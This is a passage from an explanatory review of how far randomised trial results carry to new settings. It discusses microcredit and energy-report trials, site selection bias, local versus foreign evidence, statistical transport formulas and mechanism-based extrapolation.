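The figure of 60 per cent depends on the size of the trials as well as on the differences between countries. If the standard error of each tutoring trial were 3 points instead of 2, the share of variation due to chance would rise from 31 to 50 per cent, even though the districts would differ just as much as before. Meager acknowledges this weakness and checks her result with other measures. The prediction interval is more useful for a lender deciding whether to open a branch in an eighth country. The true differences between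 sites may be moderate, but the average effect is so small that they can still reverse the effect at some sites.

An ordinary pooled analysis would have hidden some of this uncertainty. When Meager assumed the effects were the same in all seven countries, there appeared to be a significant rise in business revenues and a significant fall in spending on "temptation goods". Neither result remained significant when she allowed the effects to differ.

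Most of the variation was among households that already owned a business. For households without one, the effect on profit was almost exactly zero in every country. For business owners, it was larger on average but differed so much between countries that Meager could not predict a gain in another country. In the Indian trial, the estimated effect on existing business owners was large and significant, but in some other countries it was negligible or apparently negative.

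She also looked for programme features that might explain the differences between countries. Interest rates, loan sizes and whether lenders targeted women predicted the effects better than the design of the trials did. With seven trials and eight possible explanations, this is little more than a suggestion for further research.

### Agreement across six countries

Trials in six countries that gave very poor households livestock, training and support had more consistent results, with Honduras the only exception. An official in another country has more reason to be optimistic about this package than about microcredit.

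Six sites are still a small sample. If the package failed in three of every ten places, it would still succeed in at least five of six randomly chosen places about 42 per cent of the time. Meager also notes that Banerjee and colleagues pooled their data with a single common effect, a method that doesn't estimate how much effects differ. An effect can have the same direction at every site but vary widely in size, and that variation matters a great deal in judging whether an expensive programme is worth its cost.

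The failure in Honduras at least has an obvious explanation, which is that the chickens died. The animals' survival is a support factor for this kind of programme, so a government that copies it can check for livestock disease and choose breeds accordingly.

### Energy reports and the bias from early sites

Microcredit programmes differ in what they offer, which may explain some of the variation in their effects. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, the economist Hunt Allcott (2015) studied a treatment that hardly changed from place to place. The American company Opower worked with electricity companies to post reports to their customers. Each report compared a household's energy use with that of its neighbours and suggested ways to save. Opower tested the reports in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households.

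The reports reduced electricity use by an average of 1.31 per cent in their first year. Effects at individual sites ranged from 0.50 to 2.63 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points. The average standard error was 0.18 points, so sampling error accounts for roughly a sixth of the variance. The true effects therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.41 points, which gives a rough 95 per cent prediction interval of 0.5 to 2.1 per cent.

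Chance therefore explains much less of the variation in these trials than in the microcredit trials, but the direction of the effect is much easier to predict. The next comparable site would almost certainly save some electricity, though it might save four times as much as another site.

Opower's effects were smaller at later sites than its early results suggested. At the first ten sites, which had more than 500,000 households, the site effects averaged 1.74 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points. An analyst who treated those ten sites as a random sample would have expected an average of between about 1.5 and 2.0 per cent at the rest. The average at the next 101 sites was 1.26 per cent. Even when Allcott adjusted for known differences between the households, his predictions were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high. In a national programme, an error of that size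 would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

Allcott calls this site selection bias, and he found several reasons for it. Electricity companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme early, and their customers responded more strongly to the reports. Many companies also began with customers who used a lot of electricity and had more to save, then extended the programme to others. Investor-owned companies tended to join later, and the programme had smaller effects there, perhaps because customers took less notice of these companies.

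This did not require any misconduct, because starting with the households that will respond most is a sensible way to run a programme. But the trial sites that result do not represent the places where the programme may go next, and running more trials at the same kind of site would only make analysts more confident in the wrong average.

An earlier academic experiment was even more misleading. Researchers hand-delivered comparisons of energy use to about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb and found effects three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites.

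Other fields probably have the same problem, although it is harder to measure there. Allcott compared microfinance lenders that had taken part in randomised trials with others in a database of 1,903. About 2 per cent had taken part, and they were older and larger than the rest and had fewer staff per borrower. In the 1980s, evaluators of the American government's job training programmes approached 200 sites, and only 16 agreed to a trial.

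In principle, the remedy is to choose the sites at random, as well as the people within them. This is difficult when sites can refuse. Investigators who can't do it can at least record which sites refused and how they differ from the ones that agreed.

Selective publication can cause a similar error. Özler notes that important null results are less likely to be published, so a review of published studies may overestimate the average effect and centre its prediction interval too high. Selective publication can't explain the fall in Opower's results, because Allcott had the estimates from every trial the company began before February 2013.

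### Can a biased local estimate predict better?

If effects differ widely, an official may do better with weaker evidence from her own country than with a good trial from somewhere else. The economists Lant Pritchett and Justin Sandefur have made this argument in several papers, beginning with *Context Matters for Size* (2013).

They compare predictions by their mean squared error, the average squared distance between a prediction and the truth. It has two parts:

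*mean squared error = bias² + variance*

Suppose an official compares test scores in schools in her district that offer tutoring with scores in those that don't. Better schools may be more likely to offer it, which would bias her estimate of its effect. A randomised trial from another district doesn't have this bias, but its result will be a poor prediction for her district if the effect differs much between the two.

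The table uses the earlier tutoring figures, with a between-setting variance of 9 and a sampling variance of 4 for each trial. For the local comparison, it uses an assumed bias of 3 points and an assumed sampling variance of 1.

| Basis for the prediction | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local comparison of schools | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| One trial from another district | 0 | 22 | 22 |
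| Average of ten trials from other districts | 0 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

The variance for a single trial is 4 + 9 + 9. The between-setting variance counts twice because the effects in the trial district and the official's district both differ from the average. Averaging many trials from elsewhere removes the first difference but not the second. In this example, the local comparison is much better than a single trial from elsewhere and about as good as ten. If the local comparison's bias were 5 points instead of 3, its error would be 26, the worst of the three.

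Which evidence is better therefore depends on how large the local bias is compared with the differences between settings. Pritchett and Sandefur tried to measure both in research on education. The table gives some of their comparisons as differences, measured in standard deviations of test scores. The class-size figures show the effect of adding ten pupils.

| Subject and settings | Local estimate against a more rigorous local one | Gap between the rigorous estimates in the two settings |
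|---|---|---|
| Class size, using trials: India and Tennessee | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Class size, using legal limits on class size: Israel and Bangladesh | 0.28 | 3.76 |
| Private schools: Chile and Kenya | 0.02 | 1.08 |

In the Indian case, the mean squared error was 0.0014 for the local estimate and 0.112 for the Tennessee trial, about 80 times as large. Pritchett and Sandefur found the same pattern in all five groups of studies they examined. They called the exercise "illustrative more than definitive" because very few places have both kinds of estimate.

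One of the five comparisons, on how much an extra year of schooling raises wages, is also doubtful because its two figures seem to be in different units. The paper gives a squared error of 0.0012 for local estimates in Indonesia, apparently using proportions, and a variance of 12.25 between countries, apparently using percentage points. In the same units, the two figures would be almost equal.

*Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2015) reported that local non-experimental evidence also did better than trials from elsewhere for microcredit and migration. Its advantage shrank with more trials but did not necessarily disappear, as the tutoring example suggests. *Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development* (Pritchett, 2021) compared private and public schools in a large number of developing countries. Relying only on rigorous estimates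 from elsewhere gave a typical error three times as large as using each country's own biased comparison. That ratio rests on assumptions about the true effects, and Pritchett considers those assumptions plausible.

### Is it incoherent to apply one trial everywhere?

Pritchett and Sandefur also object on logical grounds to applying one trial's result in other settings. An ordinary comparison gives the true effect plus a bias. Suppose such comparisons suggest that tutoring raises scores by 2 points in one country and by 10 in another, and a trial in a third country finds an effect of 6. Someone who applies the trial's result to all three must believe that the comparison was 4 points too low in the first country and 4 points too high in the second. Pritchett and Sandefur call it "logically incoherent" to assume, without evidence, that the effect is the same everywhere while the bias varies.

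Özler replies that it is not incoherent for biases to run in opposite directions, and takes an example from their own paper. In Tanzania, public secondary schools chose the best students by exam, so private schools tended to get the weaker ones. In Colombia, richer families sent their children to elite private schools. A simple comparison of private and public schools would therefore underestimate the effect of private schools in Tanzania and overestimate it in Colombia, even if the true effect were the same in both countries.

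Özler is right that this isn't a contradiction. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because anyone who assumes that the effect is constant but the bias varies should say why. Researchers can also partly check the assumption. If a trial reports what an ordinary comparison would have found in the same place, they can see the direction of the bias there and whether people elsewhere seem to enter the programme for similar reasons.

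### Özler's objections to the evidence

Özler accepts that context matters but finds the measurements unconvincing. One of the largest gaps comes from a study in Bangladesh, which found that ten extra pupils in a class raised scores by 3.5 standard deviations. The effect is implausibly large and in the wrong direction, and Pritchett and Sandefur themselves call the result "clearly suspect". An average of squared errors gives such an outlier a great deal of weight.

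He also points out that some of the "rigorous" local estimates are ordinary comparisons with more statistical controls. The estimates for private schools in Chile and Kenya, for instance, did not come from randomised trials. If the better estimate shares some of the simpler one's bias, the gap between them will understate the simpler one's error.

His other two objections concern the comparison between countries. Pritchett and Sandefur measured effects in standard deviations of test scores without allowing for how well pupils were doing to begin with. They also assumed that cutting a class from 60 pupils to 50 has the same effect as cutting it from 40 to 30. Some of the apparent differences between countries may come from these choices.

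Even the comparison between India and Tennessee is fragile. The Indian trial tested a remedial programme that took the weakest pupils out of class for part of the day, so it measured the effect of class size only indirectly, and the result was not statistically significant. The size of the error also depends on which foreign trial is used. Pritchett and Sandefur cite a Kenyan trial in which ten extra pupils lowered scores by 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations. Predicting the Indian result from the Kenyan one would give an error of 0.11 to 0.13, about a third of the error from Tennessee but still about three times that of the local estimate.

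Özler also accuses Pritchett and Sandefur of attacking a straw man. He says that in more than 12 years at the World Bank he had met nobody who wanted to cut class sizes everywhere because of one Israeli study. Pritchett and Sandefur had some basis for their complaint, because the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Ruimin He had included that policy in a list of proven programmes for the Bank to expand worldwide. But a published list is weak evidence that officials ignore local conditions. By 2021 Pritchett conceded that a critic could fairly call it a straw man to argue only that results vary between places.

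### When the foreign trial wins

Allcott's data show that local evidence does not always predict an effect better than trials from elsewhere. He first predicted the effect at each of Opower's first ten sites from the average of the trials at the other nine. He then predicted it from local data alone, comparing the electricity use of customers who received reports before and after the reports began, adjusted for the weather. The typical error was 0.41 percentage points for the trials elsewhere and 2.10 points for the local comparison. Adding a comparison with other electricity companies in the same state did not help, as the error was then 2.14 points.

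The local method did badly because electricity use changes for many reasons, and those changes were large enough to obscure the reports' small effect. Pritchett wrote in 2021 that the score was "0-3 against rigorous evidence" and that there were as yet no empirical examples in its favor. Allcott had published one in 2015, although it was about American households and Pritchett was writing about development.

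Meager argues that Pritchett and Sandefur overestimated how much the effects of microcredit differ, because they compared the separate trial results without removing the sampling error. Their comparison is fair for an official who relies on a single foreign trial, since she can't remove its sampling error, but it is less fair for someone who combines all seven trials.

The cases on each side are too few, and too unlike one another, to support a general rule. *The Parable of the Visiting Impact Evaluation Expert* (2013), a Center for Global Development blog post on the first paper, acknowledges that for perhaps 99 per cent of policy questions it is "impossible to know which risk is greater".

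An official can use both kinds of evidence. In the tutoring example, the local comparison and the average of ten foreign trials each have a mean squared error of about 10. If their errors are unrelated and the local bias could go in either direction, averaging the two estimates reduces that to about 5. Pritchett, too, says he doesn't want decision makers to ignore rigorous evidence from elsewhere.

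Pritchett and Sandefur recommend running far more trials, inside the organisations that will use the results, and Özler agrees that there is "no substitute for experimenting on your own". A local trial removes most of the difference between settings, as well as the bias of a non-randomised comparison. An official without the time or money for a local trial has to guess how large each of these errors is. She would have some basis for the guess if trials also reported the result of a non-randomised comparison.

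## Can statistical adjustment carry a result to a new population?

An official who can't run a local trial may still know how her population differs from the one in another trial. If a training course mainly helps young people and most of the unemployed people in her town are older than the trial's participants, she should expect a smaller effect than the trial found, and statistical adjustment can estimate how much smaller.

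### Reweighting by age

Suppose a city runs a trial of a course that teaches unemployed people to find work online. An official in a nearby town wants to know what the course would do there. She takes four steps:

1. She divides the trial's participants into age groups.
2. In each group, she subtracts the mean earnings of the comparison group from those of the people offered the course. This gives the effect for that age group.
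3. She finds out what share of her town's unemployed people belong to each age group.
4. She multiplies each effect by the town's share and adds up the results.

| Age | Effect on monthly earnings in the trial | Share in the city's trial | Share in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | $90 | 50% | 20% |
| 30 to 49 | $50 | 30% | 30% |
| 50 to 64 | $10 | 20% | 50% |
| Average effect | | $62 | $38 |

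Statisticians call the division into groups stratification. Reweighting, another method, gives the same answer. It weights each participant by the share of the town's population in their age group divided by the share of trial participants in that group, so the youngest count 0.4 times, the middle group once and the oldest 2.5 times.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it depends heavily on a few older participants. If earnings vary equally within every age group, a reweighted trial of 1,000 people is about as precise as an unweighted trial of 613.

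Adjusting for more characteristics is harder. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 groups, many of which would be empty. Analysts therefore usually build a statistical model to estimate how common each kind of person is in the target population relative to the trial, and use its predictions as weights.

### An effect modifier that nobody measured

Age may matter only because it is correlated with something else. Suppose the course raises earnings by $100 a month for people who already have computer skills and has no effect for anyone else. In the city, 90 per cent of the youngest group have these skills, 50 per cent of the middle group and 10 per cent of the oldest, which produces the effects in the table. Computer skills are an effect modifier, a variable on which the size of the effect depends, but the investigators did not record them.

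The official's prediction of $38 is correct only if people of each age in her town are as likely to have computer skills as people of that age in the city. Here are two towns with the same ages but different skills:

| | Town with few computers | Town where a large office closed |
|---|---|---|
| Share with computer skills, youngest to oldest | 60%, 30%, 10% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| City's result without adjustment | $62 | $62 |
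| Prediction after adjusting for age | $38 | $38 |
| True average effect | $26 | $77 |

Adjusting for age reduces the error from $36 to $12 in the town with few computers, but increases it from $15 to $39 in the town where the office closed. The official can't tell from the trial's data which of these towns is more like her own.

Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005), in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, call the assumption she needs "unconfounded location". It means that among people with the same measured characteristics, average outcomes with the programme would not differ between locations, and neither would average outcomes without it. The economists point out that investigators could guarantee this only by randomly assigning people to locations, and that choosing the trial's location at random is not enough.

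### An age group missing from the trial

If the city's trial had excluded everyone over 50, the official could not calculate a weight for the oldest group, because that would mean dividing 50 per cent by zero. The trial would lack overlap, which requires every relevant kind of case in the target population to occur in the study as well.

She can still estimate an average effect of $66 for the younger half of her town's unemployed people, and Hotz and colleagues suggest narrowing the question in this way. But she has no estimate for the older half. A computer program may still produce one by drawing a straight line through the effects for the two younger groups, $90 and $50, and extending it to the older half, which gives $10. That happens to be correct in this example, but she could not have known it.

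Overlap also has to hold for combinations of characteristics. A trial might include older people and people with computer skills, but no older people with computer skills.

The problem is worse for characteristics of a whole place. Everyone in the city's trial faces the same local unemployment rate, so if the town's rate is different, nobody in the trial faces it. Hotz and colleagues call such influences "macro-effects". A trial in a single city can't show how the effect changes with unemployment, however many people it enrols.

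### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

To choose what to adjust for, the official needs an account of why the two populations differ. In *External Validity* (2014), the computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim show how to write this account down and work out what follows from it. They call an effect transportable if one can compute it for the target population by combining trial and observational data from the study population with observational data from the target.

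Their main example is a trial in Los Angeles whose result somebody wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the formula is:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

- x is the treatment a person gets, and y is the outcome.
- z is a measured characteristic, here age.
- P is a probability in the study population, and P* is a probability in the target population.
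- The vertical bar means "given".
- do(x) means that somebody sets the treatment to x, as investigators do in a trial. Without the "do", P(y | x) would describe people who got the treatment in the ordinary way, often by choosing it.
- Σz means "add up over all values of z".

For each age, the formula multiplies the probability of an outcome under the treatment in Los Angeles by the share of New Yorkers who are that age, then adds up the results. The effect of the treatment in New York is the difference between this sum and the same sum calculated without the treatment. The official's calculation for her town uses the same formula, with average earnings in place of probabilities.

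The formula is correct only under certain causal assumptions, which Pearl and Bareinboim represent in a selection diagram. Arrows in the diagram run from causes to their effects. Each square "selection node" points to a variable that may arise differently in the two populations, either because the process that produces it differs or because its unmeasured causes are distributed differently.

Adding a selection node is cautious because it only allows for a possible difference between the two places. Leaving one out requires the stronger assumption that the variable arises in the same way in both. If every variable has a selection node, the trial can't contribute anything to the prediction.

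In the diagrams below, unmeasured causes may influence both who gets the treatment and what happens to them.

| Causal arrows | Selection node points to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Age → treatment; age → outcome; treatment → outcome | Age | Transfer by reweighting for age |
| Treatment → cholesterol → outcome; treatment → outcome | Cholesterol | Transfer by a different formula |
| Treatment → outcome | Outcome | No transfer |

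The age diagram applies to the Los Angeles and New York example. No selection node points to the outcome, because the effect at each age is assumed to be the same in both cities.

In the cholesterol diagram, a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering cholesterol, and the two populations differ in how strongly cholesterol responds to it. Reweighting by the overall share of people with each cholesterol level would be wrong, because the drug itself changes those shares. The correct formula is:

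P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

The only new term is the last one, which is the share of people taking the drug in the target population who have each cholesterol level. Suppose that in the trial, 5 per cent of treated patients with low cholesterol have a heart attack, as do 15 per cent of those with high cholesterol. If 80 per cent of treated patients reach a low level, the overall risk among treated patients is 7 per cent. If, according to medical records, only half of the people taking the drug in the target population reach that level, the predicted risk there is 10 per cent.

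This prediction doesn't require another trial, but it requires that no unmeasured cause influences both whether people take the drug and their cholesterol. It also requires records of people who already take the drug in the target population, so an official couldn't use this formula for a programme new to her town.

Transfer is impossible when the selection node points to the outcome and unmeasured causes influence both treatment and outcome. The training course would be such a case if unmeasured computer skills affected both enrolment and earnings, and the town and city differed in those skills. Two different accounts of the town could then fit all the available data equally well but imply different effects of the course.

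The official can sometimes get an answer even when a selection node points to the outcome. If no unmeasured cause influenced both treatment and outcome, she could compare people in her own town who had and hadn't taken the course, and wouldn't need the trial. Differences in how readily people take up a treatment don't prevent transfer, because random assignment in the trial removes their influence.

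*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) provides a procedure that finds a correct transport formula for a given diagram whenever one exists. Drawing the diagram is the difficult part, since data alone can't always show which one is right. In an example from Pearl and Bareinboim, the investigators recorded participants' language skills but not their ages. Skills could differ between the cities because New Yorkers learn languages younger or because New Yorkers are older, and the recorded data could look the same either way. The Los Angeles result applies without adjustment in the first case but may need adjustment in the second.

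### Muller's objection

The economist Seán Muller objects that these methods need the causal knowledge that trials were meant to make unnecessary, and Deaton and Cartwright endorse the objection. Investigators can estimate an average effect without knowing the support factors, but to adjust it for another population they have to know which characteristics change the effect and how the populations differ in them.

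Pearl and Bareinboim accept that drawing a selection diagram takes even more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram. But they argue that anyone who applies a result elsewhere makes assumptions of this kind, and that it is better to state them so that others can criticise them. They complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

Researchers can also test some of the assumptions. For example, a diagram may imply that two variables are unrelated among people of the same age, and researchers can check this against data. Hotz and colleagues propose a test that uses trials run in different places. If location makes no difference after adjusting for people's characteristics, the comparison groups in two places should have the same adjusted outcomes.

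Passing this test doesn't prove that the effect will carry over. Computer skills might not affect the earnings of people who don't take the course. The comparison groups in the city and the town would then match even if the course had different effects in the two places.

Muller is right that adjustment can't replace causal knowledge. But his objection isn't a reason to use the city's result unadjusted, because the official would then be assuming that the mix of people in her town makes no difference to the average effect. The selection diagram at least shows what she has to find out, and sometimes what she can ignore.

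### Putting limits on the error

An official who doubts her assumptions can calculate a range of possible effects instead of a single figure. In the trial that excluded people over 50, the younger groups contribute $33 to the town's average effect, and the oldest group contributes half of the course's effect on them. If she assumes that this effect is between a loss of $50 and a gain of $100, the average effect must be between $8 and $83. The course would do harm on average only if older people lost more than $66 a month.

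She can treat an unmeasured modifier in a similar way. Suppose she suspects that computer skills increase the course's effect by $100. If the share of people with these skills differs from the city's by at most 20 percentage points, on average across her town's age groups, her prediction of $38 is off by at most $20, and the true effect is between $18 and $58. This range would include the true effect in the town with few computers, but not in the town where the office closed. The range is reliable only if the assumed limit of 20 points is correct.

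Andrews and Oster (2019), in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, offer a method for trials whose participants come from the target population but may not represent it. They start with the change that adjusting for measured characteristics makes to the estimate, which they treat as the bias due to those characteristics. The total bias is then approximately:

*total bias ≈ Ψ × bias due to measured characteristics*

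Ψ (psi) is 1 if unmeasured characteristics add no bias and 2 if they add as much as the measured ones, in the same direction. Researchers can't calculate Ψ from the data, so they calculate how large it would have to be to reduce the effect to zero and judge whether a value that large is plausible.

Andrews and Oster apply this to an experiment on working from home at a Chinese call centre. About half the workers volunteered, and the experimenters randomly assigned the eligible volunteers to work at home or in the office. Volunteers commuted for an average of 112 minutes, compared with 97 for the whole workforce, and were more likely to have children. Working from home raised job performance by 0.271 on the study's scale. Adjusting for measured differences increased the estimate for the whole workforce to 0.289, and a Ψ of 2 would increase it to 0.309. The effect would fall to zero if Ψ were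 −14.7, which means the unmeasured bias would have to be nearly 16 times as large as the measured bias and in the opposite direction.

This is reassuring only if the measured characteristics matter. If the researchers had recorded only workers' shoe sizes, adjustment would have changed the estimate very little, and even a modest unmeasured bias would have looked large by comparison. Andrews and Oster argue that commuting time and having children probably influence who wants to work from home. Their approximation also assumes that volunteers differ only slightly from other workers in the ways that matter, so it is less useful for predicting a programme's effect in another country.

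*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) cites recent work on these methods, including studies of sharper bounds, failures of overlap in Ugandan cash transfer programmes, and whether measured differences between populations help predict how well effects carry over.

### Testing only the direction of the effect

Sometimes an official only needs to know whether a programme will help. Egami and Hartman propose a test for this weaker claim, which uses results from several sites, or from several versions of the treatment or outcome. They assume that the effect in the target setting lies between the smallest and largest of the true effects studied, so if all of these are positive, it must be positive too.

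Suppose five towns test the training course. Each town's *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed there if the course did not help. The five values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20. To show that the course helped in at least four towns, an analyst sets aside the three smallest values, takes the smaller of the remaining two and doubles it to allow for two chances of a lucky result. This gives 0.04, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. To show that the course helped in all five towns, she has to use the largest value, 0.20, which is above the threshold.

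She can therefore conclude that the course helped in at least four of the five towns, but the official still doesn't know whether it would help in hers. The evidence is encouraging if her town resembles the four successes more than the doubtful one. *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication* (Slough and Tyson, 2025) has since set out a formal framework for accumulating evidence that also deals with whether effects have the same sign.

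### Choosing varied sites in advance

Egami and Hartman's assumption is more plausible if investigators deliberately choose sites that differ in ways likely to matter, which is called purposive site choice. For the training course, they might include towns with high and low unemployment, and towns where computer skills are common and towns where they are rare. Purposive site choice also improves overlap, because more kinds of people and places will have counterparts in the trials.

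The number of sites limits what investigators can learn about how differences between places change the effect. Hotz and colleagues point out that trials in two towns with different unemployment rates are enough to fit a straight line at most. Investigators could not tell from two towns whether the effect changes steadily with unemployment or falls suddenly above a certain rate. More towns would allow a more realistic model, but investigators would still have to assume something about the shape of the relationship.

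Choosing trial sites by their measured characteristics doesn't always work better than choosing them at random. *AExGym* (2024), a set of benchmarks for designing experiments, simulated this choice with data from Meager's study of microcredit. The task was to test microcredit at a few sites and then predict whether its effects elsewhere were positive or negative. A standard "optimal" design did worse than random selection. The data covered only seven countries, so this isn't strong evidence against choosing sites by their characteristics in general.

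### Predicting a site that analysts held back

The most direct way to check an adjustment method is to use it where a trial has already taken place. Analysts set aside the outcomes from one site, predict them using data from the other sites, and compare the prediction with the actual outcomes.

Hotz and colleagues did this with four randomised trials of American job training programmes from the 1980s, in Arkansas, Baltimore, San Diego and Virginia. The programmes served people on welfare, ranged from help with job searches to training at work, and cost between $118 and $953 per trainee. To ensure overlap, Hotz and colleagues kept only women whose children were all at least six years old, which left 7,916 people.

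They matched each woman at the held-out site with the most similar woman at the other three sites, using education, race, marital history, number of children and earnings in the previous year. They then adjusted for remaining differences and for local employment and pay. They predicted average outcomes separately for trainees and for women in the comparison groups.

They concluded that the predictions were fairly accurate for women who had worked in the previous year and poor for those who hadn't. In San Diego, for example, the error in first-year earnings for the comparison group was $181 among women with recent work, or about 5 per cent of their average earnings. Among women without recent work, it was $285, or 28 per cent.

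Most of the adjustments did little to help. The table shows the average size of the errors in first-year earnings for the comparison groups at the four sites.

| Adjusted for | Recent work | No recent work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | $211 | $302 |
| Personal characteristics | $192 | $281 |
| Personal characteristics and past earnings | $218 | $281 |
| All of these and local economic conditions | $290 | $491 |

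Separating women with and without recent work was useful, but adjusting for local economic conditions increased the average error, perhaps because only three sites remained for estimating how those conditions affected earnings. Predictions that used all three sites were still generally better than those from a single site. For the San Diego comparison group with recent work, the error was $181 using all three sites and $1,278 using Arkansas alone.

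The study's results are less encouraging for predicting a programme's effect. The error in a predicted effect is the difference between the errors for trainees and for the comparison group. The table shows the size of this error for first-year earnings, calculated from the fully adjusted results.

| | San Diego | Arkansas | Baltimore | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent work: effect in the trial | $290 | −$210 | −$250 | $160 |
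| Recent work: error in the predicted effect | $279 | $1,268 | $6 | $777 |
| No recent work: effect in the trial | $360 | $330 | $190 | $70 |
| No recent work: error in the predicted effect | $41 | $345 | $31 | $189 |

For women without recent work, average earnings were harder to predict but the effects were easier, because the errors for trainees and the comparison group partly cancelled out. These figures are rough, since only 125 of the Arkansas women had worked recently and the trials' own estimates of the effects for women with recent work were also uncertain. Still, accurate predictions of people's earnings don't guarantee an accurate prediction of what a programme adds to them.

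In an earlier draft, Hotz and colleagues said that differences in the content of the programmes were the likely cause of the errors, but in the published version they concluded that these differences mattered little. A World Bank blog post explains that Carlos Flores and Oscar Mitnik later extended the method to programmes with many sites, which lets a policymaker use all the sites at once to predict the effect in her own area.

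In Allcott's study of home energy reports, adjusting for differences between households was not enough to predict the effect at new sites, partly because the sites also differed in ways that household data did not capture.

Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2015), in *From Local to Global*, used census data from around the world, going back to 1960, to repeat a natural experiment 166 times. The experiment relies on the fact that parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third, which economists use to study how family size affects parents' work. With this many settings, they could compare which information best predicted the effects elsewhere, and characteristics of the setting reduced prediction errors more than characteristics of individuals did.

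This study used a natural experiment rather than a randomised trial of a policy, so its result may not apply to training courses or energy reports. But it suggests that an official who adjusts only for differences between people may miss more important differences between settings. Dehejia and colleagues could study those differences because they had 166 versions of the same natural experiment. Most officials have only a few trials, so they need another way to work out which features of a setting matter.

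## Can knowledge of mechanisms carry a result to a new setting?

One way to judge whether a result will hold in a new setting is to find out how the treatment produces its effect, then look for anything in that setting that would interfere. *External Validity and Policy Adaptation* (Williams 2018) begins with a case where policymakers did not do this. In 2015 Zimbabwe introduced a new HIV treatment nationwide. Randomised trials had found it better than the previous one, and the World Health Organization recommended it throughout sub-Saharan Africa. Large numbers of patients soon stopped taking it. One of its drugs, efavirenz, can cause hallucinations and suicidal thoughts in people with a genetic variant that is rare worldwide but common in Zimbabwe.

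People with a certain genetic variant break down efavirenz slowly, so the drug builds up in their blood. Zimbabwean scientists had described the variant and its effect on the drug in 2008. Anyone who knew their work could have foreseen the problem without another trial.

A mechanism is the series of steps by which a cause produces its effect. Knowing one step was enough to foresee trouble in Zimbabwe, but showing that a treatment will succeed is harder.

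### The extrapolator's circle

Before relying on a study, an official needs some reason to think it is a good guide to her own setting. Comparing the effects in the two places would require her to know the effect in her own already, and then she wouldn't need the study. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem, the extrapolator's circle, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks had earlier used a similar argument against relying on animal experiments.

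Steel proposes comparative process tracing. Investigators first work out the mechanism in the study population, then compare the study and target populations only at the stages where they have reason to expect a difference. If the populations match at those stages, investigators can conclude that the cause probably has the same kind of effect in both, without measuring the final effect in the target.

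Researchers can sometimes skip even more stages. If every difference between the populations early in the process must also show up at a later stage, comparing them from that stage onward is enough. This shortcut fails if the cause can also reach the outcome by a route that bypasses that stage.

### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and humans

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by moulds that grow on maize and peanuts. It readily causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are highly resistant. Investigators can't ethically test it on people. Surveys of people who eat contaminated food are hard to interpret, because hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer, is common in many of the same places. The animal experiments would help only if investigators knew whether humans respond to the poison more like rats or like mice.

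AOP-Wiki, a database of how chemicals cause harm, lists the main steps by which aflatoxin can cause cancer. The liver converts aflatoxin into a reactive form, which binds to DNA. The cell then fails to repair the damage properly, and the resulting mutations can lead to cancer. The liver can also neutralise the reactive form before it reaches the DNA, and rats and mice differ most in this step.

| Stage | Rats | Mice | Humans |
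|---|---|---|---|
| Liver makes the reactive form | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liver neutralises it | Slowly | Quickly | Slowly |
| Reactive form binds to DNA | Readily | Much less | Readily |
| Liver cancer | Common | Rare | To be inferred |

Humans resemble rats more than mice at the stages that explain why the two animals differ, so Steel concludes that rats are the better guide. Investigators could fill in the first three rows for humans using liver tissue and samples from people who had eaten contaminated food, without knowing how often aflatoxin causes cancer in people.

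The argument supports the claim that aflatoxin can cause liver cancer in humans, but it doesn't show how many cases aflatoxin causes. That number also depends on how much aflatoxin people eat, how well their cells repair DNA and whether they have hepatitis B. The argument also relies on the assumption that humans and rats don't differ in an important way at a stage nobody compared. Biologists can partly justify this assumption from their experience of where mammals tend to differ.

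### Does process tracing escape the circle?

In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi (2019) argues that comparative process tracing, which Steel designed to avoid the circle, is unlikely to help in typical public policy cases. He also argues that the statistical methods econometricians have proposed do not avoid the circle, because they require so much knowledge of the target that one could work out the effect there without the study.

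One difficulty is that there may be nobody in whom to observe the mechanism before a programme starts. Investigators could look for DNA damaged by aflatoxin because people had been eating it long before anyone studied it. An official considering a tutoring programme has no tutored pupils to examine. She could run a small pilot and watch the early stages, but she could then measure the pupils' test scores as well, and the original trial would add little.

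This objection is weaker when the final outcome takes a long time to appear. A pilot can show within a month whether parents bring their children to a clinic, whereas a fall in disease might take years to detect. Some facts, such as whether the clinic is usually open, can be checked before any pilot. Process tracing is better at ruling programmes out than at predicting that they will succeed, because a single broken link is enough to predict failure, while success requires every link to hold.

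Howick, Glasziou and Aronson list the circle as one of four difficulties with using mechanisms. The other three are that knowledge of a mechanism is usually incomplete, that a mechanism seen in a laboratory may not operate outside it, and that mechanisms can behave paradoxically. They still think mechanisms can reduce the problem of extrapolation, though nothing can remove it.

### Incentives for childhood immunisation

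*The Generalizability Puzzle* (Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster, 2017) offers officials a practical version of this approach. Bates and Glennerster divide a programme into a chain of claims and ask which depend on local facts and which concern human behaviour more generally. An official can often check the local facts quickly. She can assess the claims about behaviour using studies from many countries, including studies of different programmes.

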